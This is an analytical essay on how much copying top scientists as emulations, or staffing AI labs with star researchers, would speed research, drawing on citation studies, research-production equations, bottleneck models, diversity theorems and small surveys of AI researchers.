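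In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010), Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff found a similar pattern in several fields. Highly cited papers rely more on earlier highly cited papers than moderately cited papers do. We would not expect this difference if important work were built on ordinary research.

Both studies assume that scientists cite the work that influenced them. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts disputed this in *Testing the Ortega Hypothesis* (1987). They had read papers closely to identify the earlier work each one drew on, and found that the reference lists covered only about 30 per cent of it. Scientists rarely cite routine measurements, standard techniques or the person who kept an instrument working. When several papers would support the same point, scientists may cite the one by the best-known author, which is another example of the Matthew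 effect.

Zhang and colleagues found that junior group members help write many of an eminent professor's papers. A citation to such a paper counts in the professor's favour, even if an unknown student made the measurement that the reader needed.

The newcomers who entered subfields after a star scientist died also complicate the Coles' conclusion. Many had no standing in the subject, yet went on to write some of its most cited papers. A scientist who attracts few citations today may lack opportunity rather than ability, so it would be risky to dismiss the less cited majority as unable to contribute.

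The dispute could considerably lower the top-hundred multiple, recorded as 55 for σ = 1. Suppose that citations capture only 30 per cent of scientific influence, as in the papers that the MacRobertses read. If the uncited 70 per cent is just as concentrated among stars, the multiple stays at 55. If every researcher contributes equally to it, the multiple falls to 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 1, or about 17, before any correction for luck and circumstances. An even split is surely too extreme, since stars must have some uncited influence of their own, as Oettl's helpful immunologists did. But nobody has traced uncited influence across a whole field, so we don't know how far below 55 the true figure lies.

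## Does a better workforce speed up research in proportion?

Even if copies of the best scientists each do eight times as much research as a typical researcher, science won't necessarily advance eight times as fast. Researchers duplicate each other's work, they usually start with the most promising projects, and experiments take time however skilled the researchers are. To estimate the pace of discovery from the top-hundred multiple, we need to know how progress depends on the amount of research labour.

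### The research production equation

Growth economists usually start from an equation like this one, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain in detail:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

- *A* is the level of technology, such as the productivity of an economy or the efficiency of a chess program.
- *I* is the research input, such as the number of researchers.
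- β measures how much harder progress becomes as *A* rises and the easy discoveries run out.
- λ is the parallel exponent, the power by which progress rises with research labour at any given moment.
- *c* is a constant.

If a researcher of quality *q* counts as *q* typical researchers, a workforce of *N* such people has a research input of *q* × *N*, and its rate of progress is proportional to (*q* × *N*)^λ. When the copies take over, they start from the same technology as typical researchers would have. Everything else in the equation therefore cancels, and replacing typical researchers with the same number of copies speeds up progress by a factor of *q*^λ.

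There are two main reasons to expect λ to be below 1, and the first is duplicated work. In Price's model of people reaching blindly for a thousand apples, a thousand people get about 632 different apples and two thousand get about 865. Doubling the workforce therefore yields only 37 per cent more apples, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45.

The other reason is that people try the best ideas first. Suppose a field ranks its possible projects, and the *n*th best is worth 1/√*n* as much as the best. A hundred researchers with one project each would produce 18.6 times the value of the best project. Four hundred researchers would have to go further down the list and would produce 38.6 times that value. Four times the labour gives about twice the progress, so λ is about 0.5.

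Research initially speeds up by a factor of *q*^λ. The speed-up then fades as the better workforce uses up the easier discoveries, an effect measured by β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the long-run growth rate of technology as λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. A single improvement in quality doesn't change how fast that number grows, so technology eventually returns to its old growth rate, but its level remains *q*^(λ/β) times what it would otherwise have been. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/β at about 0.32 for the American economy, which means a workforce eight times as good would eventually raise technology to about twice the level it would otherwise have reached.

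### How large is λ?

Hanson doubts that progress rises in proportion to the number of researchers. He says that where people have measured the relationship, it looks more like a square root, which would make λ about 0.5. He argues that doubling the researchers in a field will probably double its papers, but not its useful progress. He adds that most innovation doesn't come from formal research, so better researchers would speed up only part of innovation.

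Hanson also argues from national spending. Only a tiny share of people work in formal research, so if progress rose in proportion to their number, countries could gain enormously by hiring more of them, and those that did should grow much faster. He sees little sign of this. But a country that spends little on research can still use discoveries made elsewhere, so national growth rates could look much the same even if λ were 1 for the world as a whole.

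λ is hard to measure directly. In American data from 1948 to 2014, productivity and the number of researchers both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. With the two so closely correlated, we can't tell whether slow progress comes from researchers getting in each other's way (a low λ) or from ideas becoming harder to find (a high β). Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for this purpose. Their best estimate of λ is 1.33, but the standard error is 0.82, so they can't rule out zero.

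Erdil and colleagues got a much more precise estimate from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine: a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. They measured progress by how much less computing power each new version needed to play equally well, and research input by the number of tests per day on the project's testing platform. However, this input is computer tests rather than people, so the estimate is better evidence about the returns to extra experiments than about the returns to better programmers. They also point out that developers may have run more tests when progress looked promising, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

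Older studies mostly give low values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates between 0.10 and 0.85, many of them from patent counts. A statistical review of published estimates put the average at about 0.2, though studies that measured research input by labour tended to find higher values.

The table shows how much each value would speed up progress if *q* is 8, meaning that the copied researchers are 8 times as productive as the average researcher. That is the multiple for the top hundred, chosen by their records, when σ = 1 and *s* = 0.5.

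| Evidence or assumption | λ | Initial speed-up for *q* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of published estimates | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Range in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 0.10 to 0.85 | 1.2 to 5.9 |
| Stockfish | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| Square root, cited by Hanson | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 4.8 |
| American productivity, very imprecise | 1.33 | 16 |

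A λ of 0.5 is a reasonable working value, and 0.75 is plausible. The lower estimates probably understate the benefit of better researchers, because most of those estimates come from periods when the number of researchers grew and their average quality may have fallen.

### More researchers, less talent

When research expands, it has to recruit people who would previously have done something else. The share of the American labour force in research tripled after the 1960s. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that such recruitment lowered the average ability of American researchers by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. It defines researchers as scientists and engineers who report research and development as their work.

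They inferred ability from earnings. Researchers who left the profession had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than the average researcher. Researchers' earnings also became more spread out, as we would expect if the profession had taken in more people of lower ability. Most of the estimated fall in average ability came from the expansion of college education. The share of college graduates going into research declined, which slightly raised the average.

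On these figures, tripling the share of workers in research multiplied the ability-weighted share by only about 1.5 (3 × 0.51). Research input has therefore grown much less than headcount, and productivity per unit of talent has fallen less than it seems. When Ekerdt and Wu allowed for this, the long-run growth rate that standard models predict rose by a factor of 1.85.

The estimate depends on earnings being a good measure of research ability, but other evidence points the same way. In a July 2026 appendix to a newer version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compared American inventors by the decade of their first patent. Those who started in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. Scientists and engineers in a later generation also scored lower on a military aptitude test, while other workers'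 scores showed no such decline. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the patent result could partly reflect new inventors having more knowledge to master.

If average ability falls as a field grows, counting only the number of researchers makes λ look smaller than it is. Suppose a field doubles its headcount and average ability falls by 10 per cent, so the true research input rises to 1.8 times its previous level. If λ is really 0.75, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.55. An analyst who counted only heads would conclude that λ was 0.64. Copying a scientist avoids this problem because every copy is equally able.

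The decline also affects the comparison with the average researcher. If a profession admits many less able people, its average falls, so its best hundred are further above the average even though they haven't improved. The top-hundred multiple therefore depends partly on how widely a society recruits.

### More speed or less hardware?

With *q* = 8 and λ = 0.5, a million copies of the best scientists make progress 2.8 times as fast as a million average researchers. At λ = 0.75, they make progress 4.8 times as fast. At any positive value of λ, 8 million average researchers would be needed to match the million copies, because both groups have a research input of 8 million and the equation raises it to the same power.

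When λ is below 1, copying the best scientists therefore cuts hardware needs by a larger factor than it can speed up research. A million average emulations could be replaced by 125,000 copies of the best, which would make the same progress on an eighth of the hardware. At λ = 0.2, a million copies of the best would make progress only 50% faster, but the eightfold hardware saving would still be available. Since running a human emulation would take thousands of processors, the saving could matter more than the speed, especially while hardware is scarce.

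The saving applies only to labour, because 125,000 copies might still need the same laboratories and materials as a million average researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) cites figures that put labour at about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. If emulations accounted for the same share, cutting their cost by seven-eighths would reduce the total budget by 58 per cent, making research about 2.4 times cheaper rather than eight times.

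### Can numbers make up for talent?

The standard equation treats eight average researchers as equal to one who is eight times as good. That seems reasonable for measuring the properties of a thousand materials. It seems less reasonable for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, where eight mathematicians who can't see how to begin may be no closer to a proof than one. If some problems yield to no number of ordinary researchers, quality belongs outside the exponent:

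progress rises as *q* × *N*^λ

Under this equation, a workforce eight times as good makes progress eight times as fast, whatever λ is. The hardware saving becomes even larger, because matching one copy would take *q*^(1/λ) average researchers. When *q* = 8, that is 64 researchers at λ = 0.5 and 16 at λ = 0.75.

The reasons for a low λ give this view some support. Extra researchers have to work on less promising projects, but a researcher with better research taste can find a more promising project that the others overlooked. One person who does the work of eight also doesn't need to coordinate with seven colleagues. But if stars are eight times as fast at ordinary projects and no better at finding promising ones, a workforce of stars will run out of good projects just as a larger workforce would.

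We could distinguish the two equations by giving average quality and headcount separate exponents and estimating both. Under the standard equation, doubling quality helps exactly as much as doubling headcount, whereas under the rival, doubling quality doubles progress even where doubling headcount adds little. The exponents would be hard to estimate separately from American history, because headcount rose while average quality fell, and both changed gradually.

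Emulations would allow a direct test. An employer could first measure *q* on routine problems that everyone can solve, and then give the same unsolved problems to 100 copies of a researcher with *q* = 8 and to 800 copies of an average one. The standard equation predicts that the two groups would do equally well. If the 100 copies solved problems that the average group could not solve even with 8,000 or 80,000 members, quality would belong outside the exponent. *q* has to be measured separately because otherwise we could explain any better result from the 100 copies by saying that their *q* must have been higher than 8.

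Today's values of *q* come mostly from counts of papers and citations, which largely reflect how much people produce. The standard equation is the safer choice for such a measure, although it may greatly underestimate how much the best scientists contribute on the hardest problems.

### Waiting for experiments

Researchers also spend time waiting for cells to grow, telescopes to become available or patients to respond to a drug. Suppose a project takes two years, one of thinking and one of waiting. Researchers who think eight times as productively would finish the thinking in about six and a half weeks but still wait a year. The project would take 1.125 years, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even unlimited talent could at most double the pace, because the year of waiting would remain.

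If *w* is the share of the original time that goes on waiting, the speed-up is

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*q*)

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a program helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total running time.

Waiting can slow a whole field less than this, because a biologist whose cells are growing can work on another project, and an emulation could pause while the hardware runs another one. With enough projects and instruments, a workforce could produce many more results per year even if each one took nearly as long as before. Waiting slows a field most when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when the instruments are already fully booked.

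Better researchers may also need fewer experiments. If the stars in the example could reach the same conclusion with half as many, they would wait six months instead of a year. The project would then take 0.625 years and be 3.2 times as fast, and unlimited talent could make it four times as fast. So research taste can be worth more than quick thinking, because it shortens the wait for experiments, which quick thinking can't do.

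### Thirty copies of everyone

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about a version of this problem with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour and extra computers to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

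The five thought that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were. One expected 30 years of progress in 10, while another expected 60 years of progress in 3. Most named the computing time for experiments as the main constraint. If the standard equation accounts for the whole speed-up, their answers imply a λ between about 0.10 and 0.44. That is lower than many historical estimates, as we would expect when the workforce multiplies without a matching increase in experimental equipment.

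They disagreed most about whether the copies could get by with fewer or cheaper experiments. Each gave views on how much faster the experimental part of a project would go under several improvements:

| Improvement | Lower estimates | Higher estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No bugs in any experiment | 5% and 30% faster | 2 to 5 times as fast |
| Better-designed experiments | 10 to 15% faster | 2 to 5 times as fast |
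| Smaller experiments where possible | 5% and 15 to 20% faster | 10 times as fast |

One researcher said that many people are already excellent at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could be. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, so a workforce that found the best ones more often could gain a lot. Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods work only at a large scale. Coordination could also be a problem. One of the five said that adding engineers sometimes slows a project because they all have to review each other's code.

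The scenario covers more labour and faster thinking but not better researchers, since each copy is only as skilled as its original. Forethought also found the five interviewees through personal contacts, and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid AI progress. A separate survey addressed quality directly by comparing companies staffed entirely with either their best or their median people. Still, the interviews suggest that where computing time is scarce, good judgement about experiments could be a star researcher's most valuable contribution.

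### A model of bottlenecks

Jones built a more general model, in which research consists of many tasks that have to work together. The pace of progress is an average of how much gets done on each task, and the type of average determines how severe the bottlenecks are. With an ordinary average, extreme success at one task can make up for failure at another, while with a harmonic average the slowest tasks largely determine the overall pace. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found that the typical field is close to the harmonic case.

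In Jones's main example, machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, yet progress speeds up by a factor of only 2.25. If artificial intelligence can do only half of the machines' tasks, the factor falls to 1.44. Jones points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at nearly that rate.

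We can turn the model around and improve the people instead. Let *L* be the share of research spending that goes on people. In the harmonic case, a laboratory with a fixed budget speeds up by

1 / (1 − *L* + *L*/√*q*)²

This is higher than Amdahl's law would give, because the laboratory can move money from the work its people now finish quickly to the instruments that slow them down. The table shows the results for *q* = 8. The shares at the two extremes are made up.

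| Share of spending on people | Budget stays in place | Laboratory moves budget | Limit with unlimited talent and a movable budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, mostly experiments | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two-thirds, the overall average | 2.4 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 95%, mostly thinking | 5.9 | 6.7 | 400 |

Jones expects the same contrast between fields. Extreme intelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but only modestly in drug development or particle physics. A society with a limited number of copies of star scientists would therefore speed up research most by assigning them to the fields that depend least on experiments. The economy as a whole would gain less than those fields, because slow progress elsewhere would hold it back.

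The middle figure of 3.1 is close to the 2.8 from the standard equation with λ = 0.5. Jones's model leaves out duplicated work, but multiplying the two effects together would count some of the delay from scarce instruments twice, because historical estimates of λ already include part of it.

Bottlenecks can also make a workforce of copies more valuable, because less able colleagues can be bottlenecks too. Ahmadpoor and Jones based their estimates on differences between the people in research teams. Suppose two researchers share a project equally and its output is the harmonic average of their abilities. If one is an average researcher with an ability of 1 and the other is a star with an ability of 8, the output is only 1.8. Replacing the average researcher with a second copy of the star raises it to 8. If most research works like this, the records of stars who worked with ordinary colleagues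 understate what a team of only stars could do.

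## What is lost when all researchers are copies of a hundred people?

A team of copies of one star scientist has no weak members, but every member has the same habits and blind spots. New copies start with the same memories, so they tend to find the same explanation plausible, try the same method first and overlook the same alternatives. Their thinking overlaps less as they gain different experience, but they all keep the education and tastes they started with.

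The same thing happens when copies check each other's work. Suppose an ordinary referee misses a certain kind of error 30 per cent of the time and a star misses it 10 per cent of the time. If three ordinary referees err independently, they will all miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). If three copies of the star overlook exactly the same errors, they will all miss it 10 per cent of the time, no better than one copy alone.

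### A hundred attempts at one problem

Suppose 100 different researchers each attempt the same hard problem, their results follow a bell curve, and only the best result matters. If the attempts are independent, the best result will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Now suppose 100 copies of one person attempt it instead. Their results are correlated, because the copies know the same things and favour the same approaches. If the correlation is ρ, each result is the sum of a part that all the copies share, with variance ρ, and a part that differs from copy to copy, with variance 1 − ρ. Only the second part varies among the copies, so their best result is on average

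2.5 × √(1 − ρ)

above their own average. With ρ = 0.8, that is about 1.1. The copies therefore win only if their average is at least 1.4 standard deviations higher than that of the ordinary researchers. A copy's average attempt would have to be better than about 92 per cent of ordinary attempts.

| Correlation between copies' attempts | Best of 100, above the copies' own average | Lead in average quality the copies need |
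|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Variety matters more as the number of attempts grows. If the copies make 10,000 attempts with a correlation of 0.8, their average quality must be 2.1 standard deviations higher for their best attempt to match, on average, the best of 10,000 independent attempts.

The example assumes that everybody works separately. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared this arrangement with one in which each person builds on the previous person's solution. Which worked better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem. The example also assumes that only the best result counts. If the task is to measure a thousand materials, the total counts instead, and correlated attempts don't lower the expected total.

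Somebody also has to recognise the best result. According to *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, most models of scientific communities assume that scientists with the same evidence agree on how good an approach is, although real scientists sometimes disagree. Copies of one person would probably agree more often, but they could all reject the same good idea.

### How alike are one person's attempts?

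Nobody has measured this correlation for research, and AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, relies on a guess at the penalty for lack of diversity. The best data on repeated attempts come from a Dutch casino chain, which offered a prize of €100,000 in a contest to guess the number of objects in a container. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed 1.2 million of these guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. Many visitors guessed more than once. Two guesses by the same person had a correlation of more than 0.8 if made at the same time, and about 0.5 if made several weeks apart.

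Averaging guesses cancels out random errors, but one person's guesses also share a bias that averaging can't remove. If the errors in one person's guesses have a correlation of ρ, averaging unlimited guesses from that person is as good as averaging one guess each from 1/ρ people. After removing the effects of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem estimated 1/ρ at about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about two-thirds. So averaging the guesses of a million copies of one person would be less accurate than averaging one guess each from two ordinary people, provided the copied person is no better at guessing than anyone else.

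Research differs from guessing in ways that could move the correlation in either direction. A project takes many steps, and chance events along the way can send two copies in different directions. But visitors who entered several guesses at once may have spread them out deliberately, which copies working separately could not do unless an employer instructed them to. Earlier experiments found that averaging helps more when people base their second estimate on different assumptions. Time apart may be less reliable. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, confirmed that averaging two guesses by the same person helps, whether the second guess comes immediately or three weeks later, but according to van Dolder and van den Assem they did not find that the delay increased the benefit.

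Citations suggest a lower correlation. The Q model attributes 18 per cent of the variation in citations to differences between physicists, which implies a correlation of 0.18 between two papers by the same physicist. But those papers were on different problems, and copies working on the same problem would surely be more alike. A range of 0.5 to 0.8 seems reasonable for new copies that work separately without being told to differ.

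The physicists also give a rough idea of whether a copied star would have a large enough lead. On a bell curve, the best hundred of 10 million people average 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. The spread in Q was 0.43 times the spread in the impact of single papers, so a person that far ahead in Q would lead by 1.9 on the scale used in the table. If copies inherit half of that lead, they would be about 1.0 ahead, so they would beat 100 ordinary researchers at a correlation of 0.5 and lose to them at 0.8.

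### When can a diverse group beat the ablest?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, proved a theorem that seems to settle the matter in favour of variety. A small example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, a critique of their work, makes the idea easy to see. A problem has four possible solutions, which we can value at 25, 50, 75 and 100. Three people can each improve some of them:

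| Starting solution | A turns it into | B turns it into | C turns it into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 69 | 69 |

A is the best of the three, but a team of A's copies averages 75, the same as A alone, because none of them can improve a solution worth 50. B and C are both less able than A, but they average 81 when they take turns, because C can raise a solution from 25 to 50 and B can then raise it to 75.

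The theorem has four main conditions:

- Nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- Nobody working alone always finds the best solution.
- For every solution except the best, somebody in the pool can improve it.
- One person in the pool has the highest average.

Under these conditions, Hong and Page proved that a large enough group drawn at random will do better than an equally large group of the best performers from a much larger draw. The random group eventually includes everybody in the pool, so it never gets stuck. The group of top performers eventually consists only of copies of the single best person, who sometimes fails.

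In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Abigail Thompson found that the "diversity trumps ability" theorem needs a further condition, that no two solutions are equally good. She also argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. To use it for hiring, an employer would need unlimited clones of every applicant. In her example, 50 random draws from six applicants beat the best 50 of 10,000 draws, because the best 50 are all clones of the same applicant.

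That makes the theorem useless for hiring people, but a society with emulations could hire the same applicant 50 times. Thompson's more relevant objection here is that the theorem assumes copies working together do no better than one copy. She points out that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would divide up the house. Emulations could divide up the work too, so the theorem exaggerates how much a workforce of copies would lose.

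In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) cite replies to Thompson by Page and by Daniel Kuehn. They conclude that the condition missing from the original theorem is easy to add and that her other criticisms do little to weaken political theorists' use of the theorem. Romaniega disagrees and offers a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity when there are no clones, under assumptions he considers more realistic. Neither theorem shows how large the advantage would be in a real research group.

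### What the simulations add

Hong and Page also simulated solvers searching a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12, and moved forward whenever one of those steps led to a higher value. Ten random solvers taking turns reached an average of 94.5, while the ten best reached 92.6. The best ten shared many step lengths, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

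Ability hardly varied in this simulation. In one run, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so even a small benefit from variety could outweigh the difference. Scientists differ far more than that, even after allowing for luck.

The best solvers were also mostly lucky. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, a longer version of Grim and colleagues' paper, reports a correlation of only 0.16 between a solver's scores on two random rings. When neighbouring positions had similar values, giving solvers slopes to climb, the correlation rose above 0.95 and the best solvers had something like real skill. Groups of the best then usually won, but by very little (0.760 to 0.756 in one case). Random groups did better again when solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths.

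A single top solver nearly always did much worse than any group of nine. In this model copies of a solver add nothing, so nine copies of the best solver would have done no better than one.

Thompson argued that the random groups won because of their randomness rather than their diversity. When she assembled groups that were as diverse as possible, they did worse than the typical random group. Grim and colleagues got the opposite result with groups that repeated as few step lengths as possible. The results probably differ because Hong and Page's measure counts the same three steps in a different order as maximally diverse, and reordering the same methods may not help a group the way having more methods does.

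Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that nearly half of the random groups in the original set-up had all 12 step lengths between them, so they could try everything. A real research field has far too many methods for ten people to know them all. When Reijula and Kuorikoski used problems with a structure that skilled solvers could exploit, the best solvers outperformed random groups in small groups and on simpler problems. Random groups had a slight advantage when groups were large and problems complex.

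There is much less evidence from people. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when they solved an abstract statistical problem.

### Excellent teams and mixed teams

Data on real research teams suggest that teams do better when all their members are excellent. A 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones found that a team's impact is usually closer to what its weaker members achieve elsewhere than to what its best member achieves. If a pair's output is the harmonic average of its members' abilities, two pairs that each combine a star of ability 8 with an ordinary researcher of ability 1 would produce 3.6 in total. Pairing the two stars together and the two ordinary researchers together would produce 8 + 1, or 9.

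Those teams consisted of different people, though, so the study doesn't show what happens when the members are equally able because they are copies of the same person. A physicist who knows no biology can be the weak member of a biophysics team, and adding a copy of that physicist doesn't help. The finding supports teams of stars with different skills more clearly than teams of identical stars.

Grim and colleagues also tested mixed groups, in which all nine solvers searched at the same time and then started again from the best position any of them had found. Groups with both top solvers and random ones did better than groups with only one kind, and three or four top solvers out of nine worked best. A society could include some outsiders without losing much output. If copies produce 8 times as much as an average researcher, replacing a tenth of them with average researchers lowers output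 per head from 8 to 7.3. Including them would also leave room for newcomers like those who wrote highly cited papers after a star's death.

Team size and structure would matter too. Small teams more often open up new directions, while large teams mostly develop recent and popular work. Most of this difference appears even when the same people move between small and large teams, so copies could probably benefit from working in small teams. Flatter teams, in which more members help lead the research, also tend to have more lasting influence. A team of star copies would have plenty of potential leaders, but some would have to do the supporting work.

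Even small teams can lose variety if everyone adopts the same promising result. In Wu (2024), *Better than best*, simulated researchers who switched to a randomly chosen better solution sometimes outperformed those who always switched to the best one available. In Gomez and Lazer (2019), *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated communities did best when people with different abilities worked side by side. In the long run, it also helped to keep people with similar knowledge together, because this preserved variety across the community. An employer could apply this by letting separate groups of copies develop their own approaches for several years before comparing results.

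### How much of science can a hundred people cover?

In the study of 452 deaths, each star life scientist had recent papers in about seven small subfields, which suggests that even a star's expertise is narrow. At that rate, a hundred stars would cover about 700 subfields containing some 50,000 papers, while the PubMed database contains tens of millions.

Fields that none of the hundred people work in would need retrained copies, but the employer could train one copy and then duplicate it. If one copy spends ten years learning chemistry and the employer then makes 1,000 copies of it, the training averages less than four days per copy. The employer could also train copies of twenty different people in chemistry and duplicate only the one who turns out best.

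The greater danger is that a top researcher in one field will be less outstanding in another. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), by Ryan Hill and colleagues, found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work tends to have. Part of this penalty presumably comes from missing knowledge and contacts, which ten years of training could supply. The rest may come from a poorer match between person and subject, which could cut the multiple from 8 to about 3.

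Scanning people when they are young would give them more time to learn a new field and would avoid settled habits. But employers would have to choose them before they had a research record, when it is much harder to predict how good their research will be. Mature scientists who move to a neighbouring field keep some relevant knowledge and have already shown they can do research, so small moves in mid-career look like the safer choice.

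An employer could avoid most of the retraining by choosing the best person in each field rather than the best hundred overall. This would reduce output surprisingly little. Suppose the 10 million researchers are divided equally among 100 fields and output in every field follows the same lognormal distribution with σ = 1. The best person in each field would have a record about 51 times the average, compared with 55 times for the best hundred overall. The loss would be larger if talent were concentrated in a few fields. It would also be larger in small fields, since the best person in a field of 1,000 would typically have a record only about 17 times the average.

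### One original, a hundred or ten thousand?

Copying more people adds variety but lowers the average quality of the originals. The table assumes 10 million researchers, σ = 1 and a workforce of a million emulations. The last column assumes that the employer chooses the originals by their records and that the inherited share *s* is 0.5.

| Originals | Copies of each | Record ÷ average | Inherited productivity ÷ average |
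|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 125 | 13 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 87 | 11 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 55 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 33 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 18 | 5 |

Copying ten thousand people instead of a hundred lowers the average record of those copied by two-thirds. It lowers the productivity their copies inherit by only about 40 per cent, because luck contributes most to the most extreme records. If λ is 0.5, the speed-up compared with average researchers falls from about 2.8 to 2.2.

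The loss from correlated attempts shrinks much faster. Suppose again that a problem receives 100 attempts, with a correlation of 0.8 between copies of the same person and none between different people. To match 100 different researchers, the copies need an average lead of 1.4 standard deviations if they all come from one original, 1.0 if they come from two, 0.4 if they come from ten, and none if they come from a hundred, with one attempt each. Originals who trained in the same few laboratories would think more alike than this assumes, so an employer should choose them from different schools of thought.

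The loss depends on how many originals can work on the same problem. If a hundred originals are spread over a hundred fields, each field has only one. With a thousand originals, each field could have ten, which would remove most of the loss from correlated attempts but reduce average productivity by about a quarter. For routine work, where results add up, the society could still use copies of far fewer people.

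## How much better do researchers think an all-star laboratory would be?

A more direct approach is to ask working researchers how much faster their own organisation would move if everyone there were as good as its best people. The closest thing to such a survey is a small one by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) in *Takeoff Forecast*, the part of the AI 2027 scenario that estimates how fast AI would improve once AI systems could do the research themselves. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they questioned eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The friends compared two imaginary versions of their company with the same computing power, one where everyone was as good as the company's best and one where everyone was as good as its median.

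The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in an all-star laboratory. For better research taste alone, the median was 3.25 times. If the effects of taste and engineering skill multiply, better engineering accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed an overall speedup of 4 times.

The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth, so it depends on two people's guesses. The respondents were friends of the same two forecasters, so they may think alike about AI research, and the two companies they were asked about were imaginary. But they had worked with both excellent and ordinary colleagues, so they could take account of advice, debugging and abandoned ideas, which citation counts leave out.

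### Replacing a company that already has stars

No real company consists entirely of median people, so 6.25 overstates what it would gain by replacing its staff with people as good as its best. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a real company is halfway between an all-median company and an all-best one on a log scale. A real company is then 2.5 times (the square root of 6.25) as fast as the all-median company, and the all-best company is 2.5 times as fast as a real one. They give a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 5.

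The halfway point is a guess, and it implies that stars make everybody else much more productive. Suppose a company has a thousand researchers whose abilities follow a lognormal distribution, and "the best" means the top one in a thousand. If the best are 6.25 times as good as the median, σ is about 0.59. The average researcher is only 1.2 times as good as the median, because there are too few stars to raise the average much. If the company's progress depended only on average ability, replacing everybody with the best would speed it up 5.2 times rather than 2.5. For 2.5 to be right, the stars must contribute far more than their own share of the work, for example by deciding what everybody else works on.

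### A slow company and a fast one

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power to use but different working time, headcount and talent.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
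| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | Everybody world-class |

The researchers guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's achievements in at most a tenth of its year. They argue that anyone who finds this plausible should expect a similar gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. They estimate that gain at tenfold or more, with a best guess of 20-fold.

These guesses limit how much quality could contribute, though they don't isolate it, because time and headcount change as well. Greenblatt and Lifland chose the headcounts so that each step would multiply progress by about 3, allowing for heavier crowding in the larger company. If the factors multiply, that leaves a factor of about 6 out of the 20 for better staff and fifty times as much working time combined, so better staff alone must account for less than 6.

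One objection is that companies already balance talent against computers, so improving talent alone might add little. Similarly, a wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research works like this. Computing power for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either people or computers becoming useless, and companies can't get much better staff simply by paying more.

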